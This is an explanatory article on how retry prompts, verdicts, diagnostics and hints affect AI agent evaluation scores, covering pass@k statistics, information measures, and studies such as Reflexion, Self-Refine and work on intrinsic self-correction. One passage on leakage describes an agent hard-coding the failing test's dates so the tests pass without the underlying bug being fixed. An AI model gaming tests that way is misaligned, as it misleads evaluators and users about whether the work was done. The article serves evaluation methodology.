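# Retry Prompts and Hints in AI Agent Evaluation: Measuring How Much of the Success Is the Agent's Own

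## Retries, verdicts, diagnostics and hints: what each tells an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a code editor or a web browser. The model uses the results to choose its next step until it submits an answer or runs out of time. Evaluators give agents tasks with checkable outcomes and count the successes. Agents often fail at first and succeed after a second prompt, which may be a bare request to try again, an error message, or advice from someone who knows the answer. Researchers study these prompts to find out how much of the later success is due to the agent and how much to the prompt.

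### One bug, eight second prompts

Suppose an agent has to fix a hotel booking program that charges some guests for an extra night. The program counts the hours from midnight on the day of arrival to midnight on the day of departure, divides by 24 and rounds up. When the clocks go back in autumn, one day has 25 hours, so a three-night stay that includes it lasts 73 hours and the program bills four nights. The agent changes the calculation to round down and submits. This fixes autumn stays, but when the clocks go forward in spring, one day has only 23 hours, so a three-night stay that includes it lasts 71 hours and the program bills two nights. The evaluator's tests include such a stay, so the attempt fails. A correct fix would count calendar dates instead of hours.

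The evaluator can now do any of the following.

| Second prompt | What the agent receives | What the sender has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh run | The original task, in a new session | Nothing |
| Unconditional retry | "Check your fix and submit again." The evaluator writes this after every submission, right or wrong. | Nothing |
| Conditional retry | "Try again." The evaluator writes this only after a wrong submission. | That the fix is wrong |
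| Urging | "This bug can be fixed. Keep going until it works." | That a solution exists |
| Diagnostic | "Spring stay: expected 3 nights, got 2." | The output of a test |
| Static guidance | "Test date code on both clock changes and on 29 February." | How date bugs usually arise |
| Targeted hint | "Count calendar dates, not hours." | The cause and the cure |
| Partial solution | The corrected calculation, which the agent still has to build into the program | Part of the answer |

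A fresh run, called resampling, starts the agent again from the original prompt and shows it nothing from the failed attempt. The agent gets no new information, but it can still succeed because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run may take a different approach.

An unconditional retry asks the agent to check its answer or try again whether or not the answer was right, so the agent learns nothing from it about correctness. The first attempt stays in the conversation, and the agent may spot its own mistake there. It may also keep a flawed approach and make small changes, for example by adjusting the rounding when it should stop counting hours altogether. This tendency to repeat or lightly edit a failed attempt in the prompt is called anchoring.

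A conditional retry is sent only after a wrong answer, so it gives the agent a verdict, which is only the information that an attempt was right or wrong. Urging also implies that the task can be done. That adds little when the task is fixing a bug in working software. It adds much more when the task is an open mathematical problem or a search for a security flaw that may not exist, because it rules out "nothing to find" as an answer. If the urging is sent only after failures, it also gives the agent a verdict.

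A diagnostic is feedback from the environment about a particular failure, such as a compiler error or a failed test. The line about the spring stay nearly identifies the cause, but nobody had to understand the bug to send it. A hint is information about how to solve the task from someone or something that knows more than the agent. A partial solution is a hint that contains part of the finished work.

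Static guidance is fixed advice about a type of task, regardless of what the agent did. It is the hardest kind of help to rank by how much it reveals, because it ranges from "Write tidy code", which reveals less than a verdict, to a long manual on date arithmetic that might contain the whole fix. Holding it back for a retry may also be unfair, since the evaluator could have put it in the first prompt. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of research on self-correction by large language models (LLMs), Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask for "best-possible initial responses", meaning that the first attempt should, as far as practical, have access to everything the correction step can use. They call a set-up unfair if, for instance, the model gets a search engine only for its corrections. Any gain may then come from a first attempt that was weaker than it had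 to be.

Research on human learners orders feedback in a similar way. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008), a review of the education literature, arranges types of feedback loosely by complexity, from no feedback, through right-or-wrong verification, the correct answer and "try again", to flagged errors, hints and full tutoring. An evaluator of agents has to move the correct answer to the opposite end of this scale, because even a short message can contain the whole idea of the repair, as the five words "Count calendar dates, not hours" do.

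### When "try again" carries a verdict

The sender's rule for when to send a retry prompt, rather than the prompt's wording, determines what it reveals. In Shute's scheme, "try again" tells the learner that the response was incorrect, and most people use the phrase that way.

Suppose that 60 of an agent's 100 fixes are right. If the evaluator asks for another try after all 100, the request is no evidence either way, and the chance that any given fix was right stays at 60%. If the request follows only the 40 wrong ones, the chance drops to zero. Mixed rules fall in between. A tester who writes after every wrong fix, and also after one in ten of the right ones, sends 46 requests, of which 6 concern a correct fix, so the chance is about 13%. In general, if a share *p* of first answers is right, and the sender writes after every wrong answer and after a fraction *q* of the right ones, the chance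 that an answer was right, given that a request arrived, is

*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*).

This equals *p* only when *q* is 1, unless the agent is always right or always wrong. "Try again" is therefore uninformative only if it is as likely after a correct answer as after a wrong one. A person who asks for a second look when something seems off is following a mixed rule, probably without having thought about it.

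An agent sees only its own conversation, not the rule that decides who gets a retry prompt. A blunt "try again" may therefore push it off a correct answer even when every agent receives the same message, so a neutral test needs neutral wording as well as a neutral rule. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a review prompt that begins "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect". The paper calls this setting intrinsic self-correction, meaning that the model must revise or keep its answer without outside feedback.

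Verdicts can also affect the score without the agent seeing them. Under a conditional rule, only wrong answers are retried, so the score can rise but cannot fall, whereas under an unconditional rule the agent may replace a good fix with a bad one. Oracle stopping ends a retry loop as soon as the true answer key, which the agent would not have in real use, marks the answer correct. Huang and colleagues object that someone who already has the answers has little reason to ask a model for them. The same objection applies to fresh runs if the evaluator stops at the first success and reports only that, because someone with the answer key selected the successful run, even though no run received any information.

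Both sorts of retry are ordinary settings in Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the documentation for the software's general-purpose agent, gives the default message for a model that stops calling tools: "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement." *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* calls this "continue prompting". The software sends the message whenever a tool call is missing, whatever the quality of the work so far, so it contains no verdict. A separate setting allows extra attempts. The software then scores each submission and lets the model continue if the submission is incorrect, which makes the retry conditional. The default is a single attempt. Evaluators can also replace the standard notice of failure with one that their own code writes for each submission. That notice can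 contain a diagnostic or a hint, but a results table that lists "three attempts" won't show the change.

### What counts as the agent, and what counts as success

The scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and scaffold together. What counts as part of the agent matters for retries. If the scaffold runs the hotel's tests after every edit and passes the errors back to the model, those diagnostics are part of how the agent works, but the same errors look like help when a person pastes them in.

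Each try at a task is an attempt, or trial, and the full record of it is the transcript. A verifier, such as a test suite, proof checker or answer key, marks the attempt right or wrong. The budget is the amount of resources the agent may use. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, the reference page for Inspect's agent functions, lists limits on tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), messages, time and cost. Experiments with feedback often count turns instead. A second prompt nearly always increases the budget by at least one of these measures, and an agent may succeed for that reason alone.

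Two measures summarise repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents whose users need consistency.

A success on a later attempt can have several causes at once. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) name useful feedback, resampling, the correction of a formatting mistake, and extra computation. Experimenters separate these causes with controls such as placebo feedback, a message that looks like feedback but contains nothing useful about the failure. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) built a placebo for code repair that showed the model its failed program and said only that it was incorrect. Comparing this placebo with a fresh run shows how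 seeing the failed program affects the model. Comparing it with a prompt that includes the real test output shows what the diagnostic adds. The placebo still gives the model some information, because it says that the program failed. Verma's broader point is that a comparison with no retry at all credits the feedback with whatever the extra attempt would have achieved anyway.

### Two errors in opposite directions

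If an evaluator sends the hint "Count calendar dates, not hours", sees the tests pass and records the task as solved, the agent gets credit for knowledge that came from the hint. The agent has shown that it can turn a correct diagnosis into working code, but not that it could have found the diagnosis itself. The estimate of what it can do alone is therefore too high.

Leakage occurs when feedback or a hint unintentionally gives away all or part of the answer, and the evaluator often does not notice. If the failed test prints the exact dates of the spring stay and the expected bill, the agent can add a special case for those dates and pass without fixing the general fault. Verma notes a risk of this kind in the code experiment, where the feedback quoted failing inputs from the same tests that decided the score. A helper who has read the solution can also leak it. Cupiał and colleagues used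 a second model as the teacher and withheld the solution from it in their baseline condition, because smaller models tend to reveal it.

The opposite error is to count a failure that one neutral prompt would have prevented. Suppose the agent works out the right repair and announces that it will submit, but never calls the submit tool, so it scores zero. UK AISI describes this as typically an oversight by the model, and the continuation message is meant to fix it. Badly specified tasks can cause similar failures. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script without naming a file path, when the tests expect the script at a particular path. Telling the agent the path resembles a hint, but it only supplies what the task should have stated. An evaluator who refuses all such help will underestimate what the agent can do.

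How strictly to score an agent depends on how the score will be used. If the hotel plans to leave the agent running unattended overnight, with no software to prompt it, forgetting to submit should count as a failure.

### Three questions an evaluation may be asking

An evaluation may measure what the agent does alone, what it does with the feedback that its real setting provides, or what it could do under strong elicitation. The same run can get different marks depending on which of these is measured. If the agent repairs the booking program after it receives the line about the spring stay, it failed alone, but it may have succeeded with realistic feedback. That depends on whether the spring test is in the hotel's own suite. If it is, the agent would have received that line in daily use. If only the evaluator has the test, the hotel's tests would have passed and the hotel would have put the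 faulty fix into service.

To measure what an agent does alone, the evaluator fixes the task, scaffold and budget in advance and adds nothing that depends on knowing the answer. An automatic message to a stalled agent is allowed if the agent would also receive it in real use. Researchers need the result as a baseline for measuring how much any form of help contributed. Buyers can use it to estimate how much work the agent can do unsupervised. Safety evaluators need it to assess dangers that involve no human helper, such as an agent carrying out a harmful plan by itself.

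An evaluation can measure what an agent does with the feedback it would get in its real setting. Compilers, test suites and customers' complaints all count, provided that the user would really have them. UK AISI's documentation gives bug fixing as a case where several attempts model the work well, because engineers also try a fix, run the tests and try again. Kamoi and colleagues class set-ups as unrealistic if they use information that is not accessible in real-world applications. Buyers usually care most about how an agent uses realistic feedback, but published scores may not tell them. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) complain in *AI Agents That Matter* that benchmarking has conflated the needs of model developers with those of people who build applications on the models. The buyer should also ask how much work the help takes. If an engineer must find the cause of a bug before writing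 the hint, the agent saves the buyer little more than the work of typing the fix. Safety evaluators have a different reason to allow realistic feedback, which is that attackers get it too, often as an error message after a failed break-in attempt. Researchers may also want to study the use of feedback as a skill of its own, as Cupiał and colleagues do.

*What it could do under strong elicitation.* Elicitation means working on prompts, tools and procedures to get the best performance a model is capable of. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for any effort to bring performance up to the level that the evaluation is about, which need not be the maximum. Strong elicitation matters most to the safety evaluator, because a low score caused by a careless prompt can be mistaken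 for evidence that a model is harmless. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds that malicious users differ in technical skill, expert knowledge and computing power, and uses elicitation experiments to judge what a model offers each type. By that reasoning, even a targeted hint can belong in a safety test if the malicious user in question would know enough to give it. The evaluator must then report the result as that of the agent and its expert user together. For the researcher, strong elicitation helps to separate a missing ability from a bad prompt. For a buyer, the score suggests what further work on prompts and tools might achieve, but it is a poor guide to how the product will perform when it first arrives.

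## What probability theory predicts for repeated attempts

Before crediting a retry prompt with a success, an evaluator needs to know how often the agent would have succeeded if it had run again without the prompt. Probability theory gives this baseline for independent attempts, as well as the most that a verdict or a hint could add if the agent used it perfectly.

### Independent attempts

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − *p*)², and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so

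pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is 0.2, the probability that five attempts all fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 67%. Each attempt adds less to the chance of success than the one before, with the second adding 16 percentage points and the fifth adding 8.

Evaluators have to estimate *p* from a limited number of runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the usual unbiased method, which is to take every possible group of *k* recorded runs and count the share that contain at least one success. With two successes in ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the formula instead gives 67%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

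If none of the runs succeeded, the estimate is zero for every *k*, but the true chance of success may be higher. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 mathematics problems that a model had failed 128 times out of 128. In fresh batches of 128 answers, the same model solved about 19.5% of them without help. For comparison, a model with a 1% chance per attempt fails 128 times in a row 28% of the time, and then still has a 72% chance of solving the problem in the next 128 tries. If the researchers had given a hint before the second batch and made no comparison with fresh runs without the hint, they would have credited the hint with that entire 19.5%.

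### Why the average success rate misleads

The formula applies to one task at a time. Benchmarks usually report an average over many tasks, and two agents with the same average can gain very different amounts from retries.

| Chance of at least one success | 1 try | 2 tries | 3 tries | 4 tries | 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has *p* = 0.2 | 20% | 36% | 49% | 59% | 67% |
| Half the tasks have *p* = 0.4, half have *p* = 0 | 20% | 32% | 39% | 44% | 46% |

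In the lower row, the agent cannot do half the tasks, so no number of retries will take it past 50%. The correct method is to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. Applying the formula to the average success rate gives the same figure if *k* is 1 or all tasks have the same success rate, and a higher figure otherwise.

Assuming that every task has the same chance of success underestimates the share left unsolved after repeated attempts, by a larger factor as attempts increase. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) shows that the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average failure rate over a benchmark can fall far more slowly because a few problems have a tiny chance of success. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure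 rate after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1). Nine attempts would then leave 10% of tasks unsolved, compared with 0.2% if every task had a 50% chance of success.

Agents show this pattern. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research problems, includes three runs of the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on each task. On the easy tasks, its average success rate was 39.6%. If those tasks had all been equally hard for the model, it would have solved 78% of them within three tries, but it solved 56%. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking workflows, the model listed as Sol made eight attempts at each of 25 tasks in one setting. It passed eight tasks every time and failed five every time. If every task had the same success rate, that rate would have to be about 87% to produce eight perfect records, and even one task with eight failures would then be almost impossible.

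Retries can reverse a ranking. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) compares a model whose chances of solving three problems are 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 with one whose chances are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. On a single try, the first model is expected to solve 53% of the problems and the second 13%. After 20 tries, the first model trails by 67% to 84% because it has almost no chance of solving the first problem.

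The mix of tasks also changes the baseline for a conditional retry, which goes only to failed attempts. Of 100 tasks from the lower row of the table, the agent fails all 50 impossible ones and 30 of the 50 possible ones. If it runs afresh on those 80 failed tasks, it can expect to solve 12, or 15%. This is the right baseline for a hint sent after each failure. If 20% of the hinted retries succeed, that is a third higher than the baseline, but an evaluator who compares it with the original 20% success rate might decide that the hint did nothing.

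Milletarì and Kundu point out that attempts can be independent for a given task and still be correlated across a set of tasks, because a failure is evidence that the task is hard. Extra attempts are therefore no substitute for extra tasks. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the average success rate had a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, which would make small differences between agents look far more certain than they were.

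### Rising scores without self-correction

Suppose a retry loop with oracle stopping allows five rounds and sends "try again" after each wrong answer, but a software fault deletes both the message and the failed attempt, so the model starts afresh each time. If the model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, its score still rises from 20% after the first round to 67% after the fifth. A graph of these scores would look as if the agent were learning from its mistakes.

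All of the gain comes from the answer key, which prevents correct answers from being replaced in later rounds. Without the key, the evaluator would have to accept the model's fifth-round answer, which would be right 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) tests this kind of right-or-wrong feedback as an approximate upper bound on the benefits of revision, and calls it "oracle-like" and often unrealistic.

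When a checker is available, pass@5 is a fair measure of what the agent and the checker achieve together. For example, a mathematician can use a proof checker to find which of five proofs is valid. But pass@5 isn't evidence of self-correction. To show that, the retry loop has to beat the same number of fresh runs, judged by the same checker.

### What a verdict adds by elimination

Verdicts can help an agent that remembers them, because it can rule out answers it has already given. On a four-option question, a guesser who knows nothing about the subject but never repeats an option has a 25% chance of having found the answer after one try, 50% after two, 75% after three and 100% after four. With independent guesses, which may repeat, the chances are 25%, 44%, 58% and 68%. Someone who knows nothing but keeps track of the verdicts would therefore get full marks on a test of four-option questions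 with three conditional retries.

Ruling out wrong answers helps a guesser much less when there are many possible answers. In the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose questions researchers often give to models, each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Five blind guesses have about a 0.5% chance of success, whether or not the guesser avoids repeating wrong answers.

Language models do not guess evenly, however, and a verdict helps more when a model gives one wrong answer especially often. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer 20% of the time, and various rare wrong answers the remaining 20%. Once a verdict has ruled out the most common answer, the chance of success rises from 20% to 50%, because the right answer makes up half of what remains. In general, the new chance of success is the old one divided by the total probability of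 the answers not yet ruled out. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to show how remembering failures could help. The rule assumes that the agent avoids its old answers and that the relative probabilities of the others stay the same. It also requires a conditional retry, given only after a wrong answer, because an agent that avoided its old answers after an unconditional retry would discard correct ones too.

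### Counting information in bits

Information theory measures the information in both verdicts and hints in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A message with probability *q* carries log₂(1/*q*) bits, so less likely messages carry more information.

For an answer with a 20% chance of being right, the verdict "right" carries 2.32 bits and "wrong" carries 0.32. Weighted by how often each occurs, the average is

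0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.72 bits.

An agent that retries has received only a "wrong" verdict, which carries 0.32 bits of information if its chance of success was 20%. The average over right and wrong verdicts is highest, at one bit, when the agent is right half the time. On a task with a 1% chance of success, the average drops to 0.08 bits, so an agent learns least from verdicts on the tasks where it most needs help.

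Errors in the verdict reduce the information further. *DIANOIA* (2026), a paper on reasoning with several cooperating models, proves that a checker that sometimes rejects right answers and sometimes accepts wrong ones always provides less information than a reliable one. If the checker in the example misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the average information falls from 0.72 bits to 0.36. An unconditional retry carries no verdict, so any gain has to come from the agent re-examining its own work. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measured how much information models gained about the correct answer by revising their work. A single revision gained close to nothing or lost information, and further revisions added almost nothing.

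A hint can carry much more information than a verdict that an answer is wrong. If 1,024 answers are equally likely and a hint cuts them to 32, it carries log₂(1,024/32) = 5 bits. To learn as much by elimination, the agent would have to give 992 wrong answers and be told that each was wrong.

This calculation assumes the agent starts with all answers equally likely. An agent that already puts 90% of its probability on those 32 answers gets only 0.15 bits from the same hint. The number of bits depends on the probabilities the agent assigned beforehand, which makes an expert's help harder to measure this way.

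### Why bits do not equal usefulness

If each of 1,024 options takes a day to test, a five-bit hint shortens the longest possible search from nearly three years to about a month. But an agent that knows the possible hints can also guess one. There are 32 possible five-bit hints, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time with the right one would succeed at least 2.8% of the time with one picked at random. If it gets hundreds of attempts, it will probably succeed without being given the hint, which then only saves time. If it gets one attempt, the hint may determine whether it succeeds. This reasoning doesn't apply when the winning idea would never have occurred to the agent, because it could not have guessed the hint.

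Bits also don't measure how much computation a problem takes. The product of two large primes already determines its factors, so naming one of them gives no new information to a reasoner with unlimited computing power. A real agent may be unable to factor the number in a lifetime, but once it is told one factor, it can find the other with a single division.

Labiad and colleagues found a milder case in their set of 1,000 hard problems. They trained a small model to write short suggestions for a larger one, such as a useful substitution or line of attack. The small model did not see the answers to the test problems, and only 0.44% of its suggestions contained the answer. Even so, the share of problems that the larger model solved in 128 attempts rose from 19.0% to 39.2%. When each problem was paired with suggestions written for another, the larger model solved 23.9%, so most of the gain depended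 on the suggestions being relevant to the problem. They helped mainly by pointing the search in better directions, and measuring only how many bits of information they gave about the final answer would miss most of that effect.

The location of the error that feedback identifies can matter more than the amount of information it contains. A proof of 20 steps, with two choices at each step and only one of them right, has 1,048,576 possible paths. Feedback that only says a path failed rules out just that path. Feedback that identifies the earliest wrong step rules out every path with the same choices up to and including that step, and since there are only two choices, it also reveals the right one. An agent that uses such feedback perfectly needs at most 20 corrections.

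Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, prove more generally that if a model can locate its earliest mistakes often enough and then avoids them, the number of attempts it needs grows polynomially with the length of the solution, even when independent sampling would need exponentially many. Feedback that finds only later mistakes does not have this effect, because knowing that step 17 is wrong does not help if the proof already went wrong at step 3. In the 20-step example, if the feedback covers only steps 11 to 20, the chance of getting the first step right stays the same for about 1,000 attempts.

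Finally, the agent must be able to use the feedback. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites an earlier study, *Feedback Friction*, in which models stuck to wrong answers despite targeted critiques from a source with access to the correct answer. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* also notes that models differ widely in how well they refine their work. The number of bits in the feedback limits what a perfect user of it could learn, and an actual agent may learn far less.

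### Repeated answers

Independent attempts can produce the same answer twice, and a model with strong preferences will often do so. Let *q*(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y*. Two independent attempts both give *y* with probability *q*(*y*)², so the chance that they match, called the collision probability, is

Coll(*q*) = Σ *q*(*y*)².

Liu and colleagues relate this to entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its answers. Entropy is *H*(*q*) = −Σ *q*(*y*) ln *q*(*y*), here in natural units rather than bits, and the bound is

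Coll(*q*) ≥ exp(−*H*(*q*)).

The collision probability is the average of *q*(*y*) when *y* is sampled from *q*. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of this average is at least the average of ln *q*(*y*), which is −*H*(*q*). Exponentiating both sides gives the bound.

A model whose answers vary less must repeat itself more often. If it spreads its answers evenly over four options, the bound and the actual collision probability are both 25%. If it gives one option 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the bound rises to 39% and the collision probability to 52%.

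The pass@k formula still holds when an agent repeats answers, because *p* already accounts for repeats. An agent that remembered the verdicts on its earlier answers could have used those repeated attempts to try something new. A model with a high collision probability may still perform well, because the answer it keeps giving may be right.

The bound also cannot by itself explain why a model repeats an answer within a conversation. Liu and colleagues trained a model on single-answer problems and then allowed it five turns per question. In 70% of the cases where it failed, it gave the same answer all five times. Five independent draws on one question would also match 70% of the time if a single wrong answer had a 93% chance on each draw. But anchoring on earlier answers could cause the same repetition in a model whose fresh answers vary a good deal. Only fresh runs on the same questions would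 distinguish these explanations.

### Sequential and parallel attempts

In parallel sampling, all the attempts are fresh runs. In sequential sampling, each attempt can take account of earlier ones and any feedback on them. Liu and colleagues prove that, for the same number of attempts *k*, the best sequential policy does at least as well as the best parallel one:

max over sequential policies of E[Succ@k] ≥ max over parallel policies of E[Succ@k].

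A policy is a rule for choosing the next answer, and E[Succ@k] is the expected chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. The proof is that a sequential policy can ignore the history, so every parallel policy is also a sequential policy. The best sequential policy therefore cannot be worse than the best parallel policy, and the four-option guesser is an example where it is strictly better.

This guarantee is about the best possible policy. An actual model follows the policy it learned in training, and it may be unable to ignore a failed attempt in its prompt. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of success on a fresh attempt but, after a failure, repeats its wrong answer 90% of the time and otherwise starts afresh. Each retry then has a 2% chance of success, and the chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 26%, compared with 67% for five independent attempts. Liu and colleagues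 also argue that each later attempt is at least as likely to succeed as a fresh one, but this assumes that earlier failures do not hurt the model in this way.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on mathematics and programming problems, using 2025 models such as Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 and prompts such as "Please re-answer." Parallel sampling did better overall, even when an ideal checker picked the best answer from each sequence. After seeing earlier answers, the models reasoned for less time and wrote solutions more like the old ones, and Gu and colleagues conclude that this loss of exploration was a main cause of the gap. Longer prompts were not the main reason, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left accuracy on programming problems about the same. Two of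 the three models tested on programming caught up when the researchers showed them errors from all the tests, including the hidden ones that decided the score, but few users could supply that kind of feedback.

Wolf and colleagues report a related failure in large reasoning models, which sometimes return to steps they have already rejected. Their proof assumes that a model never does this.

Some models gain from seeing their failures. *ReAPO* (2026), a paper on training models to make better use of retries, compares independent answers with pairs of attempts in which the model learns that its first answer was wrong before it tries again. On AIME problems, with the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the pairs matched the success rate of 2,048 independent answers with about 1.7 times fewer answers. With only a few attempts, independent answers did slightly better.

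## Self-correction and Reflexion: before-and-after studies of feedback loops

In 2023 several research groups built loops in which a language model attempts a task, gets criticism of the attempt and tries again. Scores were often much higher after the loop than before it. Critics soon asked where the model had got the information that its first answer was wrong.

### How Reflexion works

The best-known loop comes from Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*. It has five steps:

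1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator marks the attempt. Depending on the task, the evaluator is an answer key, a hand-written rule, a language model or a set of tests.
3. After a failure, a language model reads the transcript and the mark, and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The software stores the reflection in a memory, which usually holds only the last one to three.
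5. The agent starts the task again with these reflections in its prompt. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out.

In one published transcript from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from the first desk, went to the second desk to use a lamp that was not there, and failed. In its reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on the first desk, and on the next trial it went straight there and succeeded. The reflection gave it a fact about the room that it would have had to rediscover in a fresh run. Such help is realistic only if the agent would face the same room twice.

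The source of the verdict and the comparison both changed from one benchmark to the next.

| Benchmark | Source of the verdict | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | The simulator's completion signal and a rule for spotting stuck agents | The same agent, restarted without reflections | 130 of 134 tasks solved, a gain of 22 points |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles) | The answer key | The same agent, retried without reflections | 39% to 51% for GPT-4 with a search tool |
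| HumanEval (short Python programs) | Tests written by the model | One program from GPT-4 | 80.1% to 91.0% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | Tests written by the model | One program from GPT-4 | 80.1% to 77.1% |
| LeetcodeHard (40 difficult problems) | Tests written by the model | One program from GPT-4 | 7.5% to 15.0% |

Reflexion's ALFWorld experiment has the best control for extra attempts. A trial failed if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The comparison agent restarted under the same rule but without reflections, and it stopped improving after six or seven trials. The agent with reflections kept solving new tasks over 12 trials.

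On HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues also retried the failed questions without reflections, and none of those retries succeeded, so extra attempts alone explain none of the gain. But the full loop relied on oracle stopping. A narrower comparison better isolates the effect of the written reflection. When the agent saw its previous attempt but no reflection, it scored 8 points lower than the full loop, a difference of eight questions out of 100.

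The programming results do not depend on an answer key, because the model wrote up to six tests of its own for each problem. But the loop had more attempts than the baseline, which was a single program. A smaller experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems measured the effects of tests and reflections separately. GPT-4 solved 60% with one program, 60% with tests but no reflections, 52% with reflections but no tests, and 68% with both, a gain of 8 points, or four problems, over the single program. Without tests, the agent could not tell whether its program was already right, and it made harmful edits.

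Tests written by a model can also be wrong. On MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed them were incorrect, compared with 1% on HumanEval, and Shinn and colleagues blame these false passes for the lower MBPP score. But a false pass only leaves in place a wrong program that the single-program baseline would have submitted too. Unless the loop scored below the baseline by chance, it must have broken correct programs. It had many opportunities to do so, since 59% of the MBPP programs that failed the model's tests were correct.

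Reflexion also had no effect in some settings. A weaker model, StarChat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without it. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped after four trials because the agent was not improving and its reflections were unhelpful.

### Criticism from the same model

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, then criticise and revise it up to four times, until a stopping rule applied. The main experiments used no outside evaluator. They compared the revised output with the same model's single draft on seven tasks. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue rose from 25.4 to 74.6, but its score on mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1.

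The mathematics result shows that the loop fails when the feedback misses errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, so the model rarely had a reason to revise its answer. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain exceeded 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also examined unsuccessful revisions in mathematics and code optimisation. In 94% of them, the feedback was at fault because it misplaced the error or suggested an unsuitable fix. In the other 6%, the model failed to carry out good feedback.

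Generating more drafts does not seem to explain the gains on writing tasks. When Madaan and colleagues compared one refined output with four unrefined ones, human judges still preferred the refined output to all four. But a weak first prompt can explain at least one of the gains. In one task, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and the original prompt did not clearly say that it had to use all of them. The feedback step then identified the missing concepts. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, the first drafts scored well above the earlier study's corrected drafts. Running the correction loop on these better drafts made them worse.

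### Removing the answer key

Huang and colleagues' main experiment, published in October 2023, tested self-correction when the answer key is no longer used to decide when to stop. They used three benchmarks on which earlier studies had reported large gains: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and the 100 HotpotQA questions that Shinn and colleagues had used. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

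| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5, oracle stopping | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-3.5, one round without the key | 75.1 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5, two rounds without the key | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, oracle stopping | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4, one round without the key | 91.5 | 79.5 | 49.0 |
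| GPT-4, two rounds without the key | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with oracle stopping, which used the answer key to keep the model from replacing correct answers. No score rose without it, even though the reviews were the same. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three-quarters of the time. Its revisions made right answers wrong more often than they made wrong answers right.

Huang and colleagues also calculated what guessing would achieve under oracle stopping. CommonSenseQA has five options, so two new guesses after each wrong answer would correct half of GPT-3.5's errors and raise its score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% from self-correction. For GPT-4, guessing would reach 91.0%, above the 85.5% from self-correction.

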